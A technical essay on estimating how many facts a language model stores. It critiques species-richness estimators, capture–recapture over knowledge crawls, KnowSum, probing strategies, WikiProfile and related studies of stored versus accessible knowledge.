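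The Good–Turing figure is easy to confuse with the share of all facts that have appeared. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. It defines coverage as the share of all meanings that have appeared, and divides the number seen by the Good–Turing figure to estimate the total. In our example, this gives 200/0.94, or 213 facts instead of 272. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* lists the same conversion among the standard estimators. The conversion would be right if the missing facts were on average as likely to appear as the known ones, but they are usually much less likely.

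Coverage is also the safer of the two quantities to estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities, as long as the draws are independent. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most:

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For γ = 5%, this is about 16 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 1.6 points with 100,000.

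No such guarantee is possible for the number of facts. Suppose the model could also produce a million other facts, but with a combined chance of only 1 in 100,000 per draw. In 99% of samples of 1,000 draws, none of them would appear, and the Chao estimate would still be 272.

### Capture–recapture with two crawls

Another ecological method needs only two samples. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. For two crawls that find n₁ and n₂ entities, m of them in common, the estimated total is:

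total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The ten small Babylon crawls described earlier found about 1,670 entity names each, and the average overlap between two crawls (the Jaccard similarity) was 0.33. Two crawls therefore share about 829 names (2 × 1,670 × 0.33/1.33). The estimated total is about 3,360 names (1,670²/829), so each crawl found about half of them.

If near-synonyms count as matches, the shared portion rises to 58%, and the estimate drops to 1,670/0.583, or about 2,860.

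Both estimates assume that every name is equally likely to appear, but popular entities recur more often than obscure ones. If all 3,360 names were equally likely to appear, three crawls would share about 411 of them. The three published intersections contain 564, 671 and 689 names.

The estimate can be far too low when some names are more likely to appear than others. If 800 names each had a 95% chance of appearing in a crawl and another 7,700 each had a chance of about 12%, an average crawl would still find 1,670 names and two crawls would still share 829. The estimate would therefore still be 3,360, but the true total would be 8,500. Three crawls would share about 700 names, which is much closer to the published intersections than the 411 expected with equal chances.

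### What ten crawls show about the estimate from two

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* also reports how many triples appeared in at least one, two, three and so on of the ten crawls for each topic, which allows a direct test. The second column below gives the capture–recapture estimate for an average pair of crawls. The last column uses the Chao formula with crawls instead of draws, so f₁ is the number of triples found in exactly one of the ten crawls.

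| Topic | Triples per crawl | Total estimated from two crawls | Distinct triples found in ten crawls | Total estimated from ten crawls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 11,671 | 32,000 | 53,320 | 112,000 |
| The Big Bang Theory | 1,137 | 2,600 | 4,631 | 9,900 |
| DAX 40 | 1,656 | 3,500 | 5,999 | 10,500 |

For every topic, ten crawls found far more triples than the total estimated from two crawls. For Babylon, the estimated total rises from 32,000 with two crawls to about 73,000 with five and 112,000 with ten. An estimate that keeps rising as the sample grows is a lower limit at best, so evaluators should plot it against the number of crawls before quoting it.

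Even ten crawls contain less independent information than their size suggests, because triples arrive in groups. Two of the ten Babylon crawls had the same seven triples about an entity called Celestial Bull, and the other eight had none because they never reached that entity.

### False entities and paraphrases

The 112,000 figure refers to different strings, some of which are probably false or state the same fact as another string. About 61% of the Babylon triples appeared in only one crawl, and these have the most influence on the estimate.

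Paraphrases raise the estimate because an unusual wording of a common fact counts as a separate, rare fact. In the example with 1,000 draws, suppose that 20 of the 60 facts seen once are such paraphrases. Merging them with the facts they restate leaves 180 distinct facts, 40 of them seen once, and lowers the Chao estimate by 60, from 272 to 212. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups outputs by their wording and acknowledges this bias by describing its curves as upper bounds on how much is new.

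False entities have the same effect if the model invents a different one each time. If 20% of the names in each Babylon crawl were inventions that never recurred, each crawl would contain 1,336 real names, with the same 829 in common, and the estimate would be about 2,150 instead of 3,360. A false entity that the model repeats in every crawl inflates the estimate less, since it adds only one to the total.

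Biologists have this problem with DNA sequencing, where a reading error can look like a new microbe that occurs once. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* therefore estimates the true number of species seen once instead of using the observed number. For a language model, it is usually better to hand-check the facts seen once or twice, since they determine the estimate.

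The estimate is lowered if the model is more likely to produce some facts than others, while paraphrases and invented facts that appear only once raise it. Without more data, we can't tell whether 3,360 is too high or too low for Babylon.

### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, developed these ideas into a method called KnowSum (Knowledge Summation). For mathematical theorems, it works as follows:

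1. **Generation.** The model answers the same prompt many times. Each answer lists 20 theorem names, and the prompt asks for variety and for rare theorems.
2. **Verification.** A program looks up each name on Wikipedia, then on MathSciNet (a database of mathematical publications) and ProofWiki (an online collection of proofs), and discards names that none of them confirms.
3. **Clustering.** The program merges names that lead to the same page, such as "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem".
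4. **Prevalence estimation.** It counts how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on. Let n_s be the number that appeared exactly s times.
5. **Unseen estimation.** It uses these counts to predict how many new theorems would appear in a further sample t times as large as the first.

The last step extends the butterfly formula. For a further sample t times as large, Good and Toulmin's prediction is t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …, which becomes useless for large t. At t = 100, one more theorem seen four times would lower the prediction by 100 million. The smoothed Good–Turing formula therefore uses only the first k counts and shrinks their weights:

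unseen(t) = Σ h_s n_s, for s from 1 to k

h_s = −(−t)^s × P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s)

The last factor is the chance of at least s successes in k trials, each with a success probability of 1/(t + 1). Li and colleagues tested k values of 6, 8 and 10 and chose the one that best predicted held-out answers.

They ran 30,000 queries per model for theorems and 3,000 for human diseases, with 50 diseases per answer. They checked the diseases against the Disease Ontology, a standard medical list, and set t to 100 throughout. The table gives their results for items with "theorem" in the name and for all human diseases.

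| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
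| Qwen 2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

The paper concludes that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, and that counting the unexpressed part changes their ranking. For example, ChatGPT-3.5 listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but has a lower estimated total. The 20–50% range doesn't fit this table well, since seven of the nine models had produced more than half of their estimated theorems.

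### How far the extrapolation holds

Li and colleagues tested the formula by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new items the rest would contain. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits, and the predictions closely matched the actual counts for both theorems and diseases. This is good evidence that the formula works for values of t up to 3, but the published totals use t = 100, which for theorems means predicting the results of another three million queries.

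Theory suggests this is too far. According to *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), the formula is reliable in large samples only up to a t of the order of log n, and no other method can go further in general. For the 600,000 theorem names requested from each model, log n is about 13. The draws are also not independent, because a model listing 20 theorems will usually avoid repeating itself. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) allows for species that appear together and finds that the original Good–Toulmin formula is still close to the best possible, but only when the further sample is no larger than the first.

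The weights show what goes wrong at t = 100. With k = 8, which the team used for most models, the formula becomes:

unseen ≈ 7.7n₁ − 26.4n₂ + 52.4n₃ − 65.2n₄ + 52.0n₅ − 25.9n₆ + 7.4n₇ − 0.9n₈

In the example with 60 facts seen once and 25 seen twice, suppose that 15, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 facts were seen three to eight times respectively. The formula then predicts 227 unseen facts. If one of the facts seen three times had come up a fourth time, it would predict 109. The prediction of 227 has a standard error of about 360 facts, compared with 25 for the Chao estimate. The published totals have no margins of error, and the difference of 125 theorems between the two ChatGPT models could easily be due to chance.

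Some of the published totals contradict each other. Anatomical diseases are a subset of human diseases, but Mistral's estimated total is 1,723 for anatomical diseases and 1,276 for all human diseases. Theorems are a subset of mathematical concepts, but DeepSeek's estimated total is 241 for theorems and 203 for all mathematical concepts. Gemini's estimates are 515 and 478. Qwen's estimate of exactly zero unseen diseases may be a negative result that the program raised to zero.

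Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. This would happen with any data, because the weights for k = 8 approach fixed values (8, −28, 56, −70 and so on) as t increases. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that a model has few new theorems left to produce.

The choice of k can determine the result. In another test, the models answered 340 biomedical questions, and KnowSum counted the subject keywords of the documents behind each correct answer. If every keyword appeared exactly once, the estimated share of keywords already observed would be 15% for k = 6, 12% for k = 8 and 10% for k = 10, regardless of how many keywords there were. The published shares are 15% for both models with k = 6, 12% to 14% for the six with k = 8, and 10% for the one with k = 10. DeepSeek and Gemini had similar numbers of observed keywords (2,290 and 2,222),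 but their estimated totals were 19,744 and 14,898, mainly because k was 8 for DeepSeek and 6 for Gemini.

A fairer test of the main figures would be to predict the results of 30,000 queries from the first 300 of them. Until someone does this, the formula is best used to predict what another 30,000 queries would add.

### Knowledge or variety?

Even a perfect extrapolation would depend on both what a model knows and how varied its answers are. The estimated total is 3,002 diseases for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1,096 for ChatGPT-4o, but the small model probably doesn't know nearly three times as many diseases.

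A more likely explanation is that its lists varied more. DeepSeek is the clearest example of the opposite. Its eight most frequent diseases each appeared between 2,813 and 2,831 times, so its answers must have been very similar. If a model knew 5,000 diseases but always listed the same 50, none of those 50 would be rare in its answers, and the estimated total would be 50.

The sampling settings matter for the same reason. A higher temperature, clearer instructions and longer lists all raised the number of items seen and the estimated total, even though the models' weights stayed the same.

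The disease list has 11,872 entries. ChatGPT-4o's estimated total is 9% of that number, and the 589 diseases it actually named are 5%. The "54% seen" is a share of what the model would eventually list in response to this prompt, not of all the diseases it has stored. Many others may be stored but hard to elicit with such a prompt.

Differences in the amount of data also make the models harder to compare. The published counts imply about 536,000 verified theorem mentions for ChatGPT-4o but only 17,000 for Mistral. They suggest that the analysis included only about 5,000 theorem answers and 1,090 disease answers from Claude, which would partly explain Claude's low totals.

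Verification also had weaknesses. "List of Theorems" and "Theorem" were among Mistral's eight most frequent theorems. For names confirmed by MathSciNet, the program used the search term itself as the identifier, so it could count one theorem twice under different names. The method also checks only whether a theorem with the given name exists, and a model can name a theorem without being able to state it.

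### Asking until nothing new appears

Instead of extrapolating from repeated answers, an evaluator can keep looking for new facts in different ways. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, did this for three fields: deep learning, machine learning systems and probabilistic methods. They collected short statements of fact, concept or method, such as the default settings of a training algorithm. They tried four strategies on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model:

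- **Sequential.** The program repeatedly asks "What else?"
- **Reflective.** The model reviews its earlier statements, looks for gaps and tries to fill them.
- **Taxonomy.** The model divides the field into subfields and divides those again, and the program then questions it about each of the resulting subtopics.
- **Multi-perspective.** The model answers as several different experts, such as an engineer and a legal scholar, who all see the statements collected so far.

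After each turn, the program merges duplicates. It stops after 15 turns, or earlier if a turn adds fewer than three new statements or if the new statements make up less than 1% of the existing collection or less than 10% of the latest output. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then removes statements it classifies as false, vague or incomplete.

The yields below are relative to the taxonomy with four subtopics.

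| Strategy | Yield | Yield per subtopic or expert |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.28 | – |
| Reflective | 0.32 | – |
| Taxonomy, 4 subtopics | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Taxonomy, 9 subtopics | 2.15 | 0.24 |
| Taxonomy, 25 subtopics | 5.98 | 0.24 |
| Multi-perspective, 3 experts | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| Multi-perspective, 10 experts | 2.87 | 0.29 |
| Multi-perspective, 20 experts | 4.19 | 0.21 |

When asked "What else?", the model soon stopped producing new statements, but it produced 21 times as many when the program asked about 25 subtopics. If a model stops giving new answers to one prompt, that is therefore very weak evidence that it can't produce more. Yang and colleagues accordingly define the "extractable knowledge frontier" as the set of valid statements that a fixed procedure would produce with unlimited effort, so a different procedure has a different frontier.

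Even the best strategy probably did not come close to its frontier. Each subtopic yielded almost the same number of statements whether there were four subtopics or 25. If the field were nearly exhausted, narrower subtopics should have yielded fewer, so dividing it into 50 or 100 would probably have produced many more statements. Only 2.9% of the statements in the later runs with 25 subtopics were duplicates, far below the 90% that would have stopped a run for repetition, so these runs probably ended because they reached the limit of 15 turns.

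The overlap between models supports the same conclusion. For deep learning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters produced 2,674, 3,405 and 2,915 valid statements, or 8,994 in total. Merging the three collections left 8,919, so only about 75 statements matched. If the models are treated as repeated samples from one population, capture–recapture gives an estimate of roughly 360,000 possible statements. Either the field contains an enormous number of small facts, or the program failed to recognise many paraphrases.

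Paraphrases probably explain much of this. The study also compared two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, one for general use and one for programming, and measured each version's recall against their combined statements. For deep learning, the results were 57.7% and 42.2%. These add up to almost exactly 100%, so the two versions had practically no statements in common, which is hard to believe of two models with the same origin. The instructions for judging duplicates may have contributed, since they treat two statements as different if one is more specific than the other.

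With so little overlap, recall against the combined collection mostly measures how much each model wrote. Average recall rose from 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.9% for 70B and 39.0% for 405B, which the paper describes as a scaling law for knowledge. The larger models produced more statements that passed the final check, but we can't tell from these figures what share of each model's knowledge those statements represent.

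An evaluator can check whether a crawl stopped too early by questioning the model again with a different strategy. Suppose a crawl stops at 2,000 facts, and questions about 25 new subtopics then produce 500 distinct true facts. If 450 of them are already in the collection, the crawl was fairly thorough for the kinds of facts those questions reach. If only 50 are, the crawl stopped long before the model ran out of facts.

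## Testing whether missing facts are stored in the model

A crawl's output can't show whether a missing fact is absent from the model or just hard to access. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model hasn't stored a fact, because another prompt might have worked, whereas a correct answer is good evidence that it has, unless it guessed. The number of correct facts that any method of prompting produces, minus lucky guesses, is therefore a lower bound on the number the model has stored.

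### WikiProfile

One way to raise this bound is to ask about the same fact in several ways. WikiProfile, the benchmark that Calderon and colleagues introduced in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The questions are of three kinds:

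- Two include the Wikipedia text that comes before the answer, usually about 100 words. In one, the text breaks off at "along with bassist" and the model continues it. The other ends with a question about the bassist's name.
- Four include no such text. Two ask for the bassist (direct questions) and two for the band (reverse questions), once in Wikipedia's wording and once in everyday wording.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

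The team collected eight answers to each question from 13 models, with and without reasoning before the answer. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model, answering without reasoning, passes at least one of the two questions with the Wikipedia text. It counts as known if the model passes all four open questions without the text.

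| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Of all the facts, 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5 were encoded but not known without reasoning. The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but its detailed results support the higher figures. Reasoning recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro, 64% for GPT-5, and between 40% and 65% across models trained to reason. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The paper concludes that the best models' errors on such facts come mainly from failing to access stored facts, not from failing to store them.

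### "At least one" and "every"

The two definitions use opposite rules, which widens the gap between encoded and known facts. Suppose a model gives eight answers to each of three questions about five facts from the island. The table shows how many answers are correct.

| Fact | Continuing a text | Direct question | Reverse question | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Eastbay, mayor, Ana) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 of 3 |
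| (Ana, spouse, Bo) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| (Ana, occupation, baker) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| (Bo, plays, violin) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| (Hilltop, has, chapel) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |

If passing one question about a fact is enough to count it as stored, the model's score is 4/5, or 80%. If the model must pass every question about the fact, the score is 2/5, or 40%. The share of all questions passed is 9/15, or 60%. Adding questions can only raise the first score and only lower the second.

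The rules alone could produce a gap like WikiProfile's. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the rest, it would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of the facts and all four of the others for 66%, even if the Wikipedia text did not help at all. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the rules probably explain only part of the gap.

The "every" rule lowers GPT-5's score considerably. Among encoded facts, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74% and all four for about 65%, so it passed both questions in at least one direction for about 92%. If one direction were enough, about 88% of all the facts would count as known without reasoning, instead of 62%. The higher figure is more relevant to building a database, which needs each triple only once.

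The rule also widens the gap between popular and obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, 85% from the most visited pages counted as known, compared with 63% from the least visited. If the four questions were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% per question would produce this gap of over 20 points.

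On reverse questions, the models could often choose the correct band from a list of options when they had failed to name it without one. Reverse questions were harder than direct questions for 12 of the 13 models without answer options, but with options they were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

### What the 95% covers

WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. The team deliberately looked for facts that models had probably stored, so that even small models would have some to test. It then filtered them heavily:

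1. A model picked 33,709 possible answers from the pages, and further checks left 12,031.
2. The team reduced these to 5,000, balancing subjects and types of answer.
3. Only about 2,200 of these survived the writing and checking of questions. Each needed a single, unchanging answer in both directions, and the program used web search to look for alternatives.
4. People reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

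Marie Curie's 37 awards would not qualify, because a question about them has many answers. The last step also slightly favours the models, since it removes faulty questions only where the models failed.

The 95% for GPT-5 therefore applies only to facts like WikiProfile's, not to all of Wikipedia's facts or the world's. Suppose that such facts make up a tenth of the facts a database builder wants. A model that has stored 95% of them and 30% of the rest has stored only 36.5% overall.

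GPT-4.1 encoded 95.6% of WikiProfile's facts, but people judged 14% of its sampled triples in GPTKB v1.5 to be false. GPTKB's crawl reaches many obscure subjects and relations with several objects, which WikiProfile mostly leaves out.

### Could the model guess from the context?

A hundred words of context can reveal the answer. For example, a model that has never encountered the airline Airlink can still complete "based in Johannesburg" with "South Africa". The instructions for choosing WikiProfile's facts give this as an example of what to reject, but a language model applied those instructions and may have missed subtler clues.

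Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the contexts don't make most answers obvious to a small model. A larger one can combine the clues with more background knowledge. The best control would be a set of similar texts about events after the model's training ended, which it can't have stored. If it completes a share g of these correctly and the measured encoded share is m, then:

share stored = (m − g) / (1 − g)

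Even if GPT-5 could guess half of the facts it had not stored, its result would fall only from 95.3% to 90.6%, so guessing is unlikely to overturn the main finding for the best models. Guessing matters more for weaker models. If Gemma 3 27B could guess 30% of the facts it had not stored, its result would fall from 76.4% to 66%.

An evaluator can use the same formula to find out why a crawl missed facts. Suppose a crawl produced 100 of 300 reference facts. The evaluator gives the model text leading up to each of the 200 missing facts, and the model completes 120 of them correctly, or 60%. In the control texts, it guesses 20% correctly. The share of missing facts stored in the model is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 50%, which is 100 facts. The model has therefore stored 200 of the reference facts, counting the 100 it produced in the crawl. The crawl's recall is 33% of all the reference facts, but 50%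 of those the model has stored. The other 100 missing facts are either absent from the model or so hard to access that this context didn't help.

The evaluator should distrust this result if the guess rate on the controls is high, because small errors in g then have a large effect. The result is also suspect if the controls differ from the missing facts, for example if the answers are mostly dates for the controls but mostly countries for the missing facts.

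### Facts that only reasoning brings out

Reasoning helped in WikiProfile even though the questions needed no chain of deductions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with such questions. They tested three models with reasoning on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two sets of mostly simple factual questions. They measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

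Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples, up to the maximum of 100. For Qwen3 32B on one set, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. Repeated sampling without reasoning therefore missed many answers that the model could produce, and methods like KnowSum that extrapolate from repeated answers may also miss such answers.

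The team found two causes. The first is extra computation, which helps regardless of the reasoning's content. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. On the first set, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

Reasoning also helps because the model writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to produce. The team extracted these facts from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. But if the model invents some of the related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

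Pass@k can overstate what a model stores, because one lucky guess among 100 answers counts as success. The team reduced this problem in one question set by choosing relations with many possible answers. Even so, one correct answer among many wrong ones is much weaker evidence of storage than WikiProfile's majority of eight.

Even when a model reasons before answering, its results give only a lower bound on the facts it stores. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on factual questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they don't use their best reasoning for such questions by default. Further training improved their access to stored facts.

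### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach is to look for signs of a fact in the model's internal calculations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used about 1,700 questions based on Wikidata triples about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer by hand if it was missing from the sample.

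They then trained a simple classifier on other questions. It reads the model's internal state after the model has processed a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. The knowledge score for a question is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer is rated higher.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58 bus. It had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine with a similar name. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the right one ahead in three pairs, a score of 37.5%. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 62.5%. The classifier scored 100%, even though the model hadn't generated "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 answers.

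Across all models and relations, the classifier's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. The score is a fraction of answer pairs, not of facts, and random ratings would get about 50%, so the average difference does not mean that the models had stored 40% more facts than they could state.

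For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. In some of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions, the classifier still rated the right answer above every wrong one. Some of those successes may be due to chance. If the model gave only five different wrong answers to each question it never got right, random ratings would put the right answer first for a sixth of these questions, or about 9% of all questions. With 50 different wrong answers, the figure would be about 1%. A thousand answers to a hard question probably include many more than five different wrong ones, though the Volvo question had only four.

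The classifier also has an easier task than the model does in a crawl, since it only has to recognise a supplied answer. In principle, an auditor could use the classifier to test whether a model has stored a listed fact, but a database builder would first need a set of candidates that includes the right answer.

### Facts confirmed in the training text

For most models, outsiders can't check whether a missing fact was in the training text. OLMo2 is an exception because its training text is public. In *MAPLE*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 3,254 single-answer facts from Wikipedia. They kept the 1,303 for which they could find a sentence that states the fact and appears word for word in OLMo2's training text.

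Each model first answered every question once, using the most probable words. The team then sampled 20 answers at a high temperature and tested six techniques for improving access to stored facts. One technique, RECITE, has the model write a relevant Wikipedia-style passage before answering, and takes the most common answer from 20 attempts. The published counts break down as follows.

| | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 32B |
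|---|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 611 | 824 |
| Wrong at first, but correct in at least one of 20 samples | 218 | 199 |
| Missed by all samples, but correct with RECITE | 48 | 32 |
| Not reached by any of these | 426 | 248 |
| Total | 1,303 | 1,303 |

Together, the three methods recovered 67% of the facts for the 7B model and 81% for the 32B model, compared with 47% and 63% on the first attempt. These higher figures probably include some lucky guesses. For instance, a question about an abbey's religious order has only a few plausible answers, and 20 samples may cover most of them.

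*MAPLE* itself uses smaller denominators. For the 7B model, RECITE corrected 161 of the 692 initially wrong answers (23%), including 48 of the 474 that sampling never got right (10%). It also made 39 of the 611 initially correct answers wrong (6%), so its accuracy was 56%. Four techniques that adjust the model's internal signals or its choice of words each corrected at most two of the 474. To measure what is stored, an evaluator should therefore count every fact that any method brings out. To judge whether a new method improves a crawl, the evaluator should also subtract the facts that the method loses.

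The remaining 426 facts were in the training text, so the model had a chance to learn them, but Joo and colleagues note that it may have stored some weakly or not at all. For the other models they tested, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, they could only assume that the training text contained the facts.

### Models trained on invented facts

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by inventing the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, so they had a complete list of the facts.

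After training, the models correctly predicted the first token of each fact more than 99% of the time when continuing the biographies. The team then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. They scored the models on six questions about each of those 50,000 people.

When the training text contained one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

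A classifier trained on the models' internal states showed why. With one biography per person, it could identify the employer right after the person's name only about 2% of the time, but just before the employer appeared in the text, it could do so almost every time. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of the name, so a question containing only the name did not retrieve it. The main exception was birth dates, which always came first in the biographies. The model answered 33% of the questions about them correctly. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier identified nearly all the facts right after the name.

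This is the clearest evidence that a model can store a fact and still be unable to answer questions about it. It also suggests a limit on the practical value of WikiProfile's encoded facts. The model may produce some of them only when continuing the original text, and a database builder who already has that text doesn't need the model. The experiment is an extreme case, however, because facts on the web usually appear in many wordings.

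### How much a model can store

Invented facts also make it possible to measure storage in bits. A fact with 200 equally likely values takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In the biographies, each person has one of two pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. The place of work follows from the employer and adds nothing. The total per person is:

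log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) divided the number of bits a model had learned by its number of parameters. They found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of about 4.2 million such people, not counting their names. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used random sequences instead of biographies and measured 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter, which it describes as a lower bound.

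These figures limit how much a model can store but don't measure what a particular model contains. By the first estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But when only one in eight training tokens was useful, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

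Converting bits into a number of real facts is harder still, because real facts are not random. A person's birthplace makes some native languages much more likely than others, so storing the language takes fewer bits once the model has stored the birthplace. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also cites a far less optimistic estimate for real data, made in 2024, that memorising all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. At 2 bits per parameter, that would be over 1,000 bits per statement, compared with about 8 bits per fact in the imaginary biographies.
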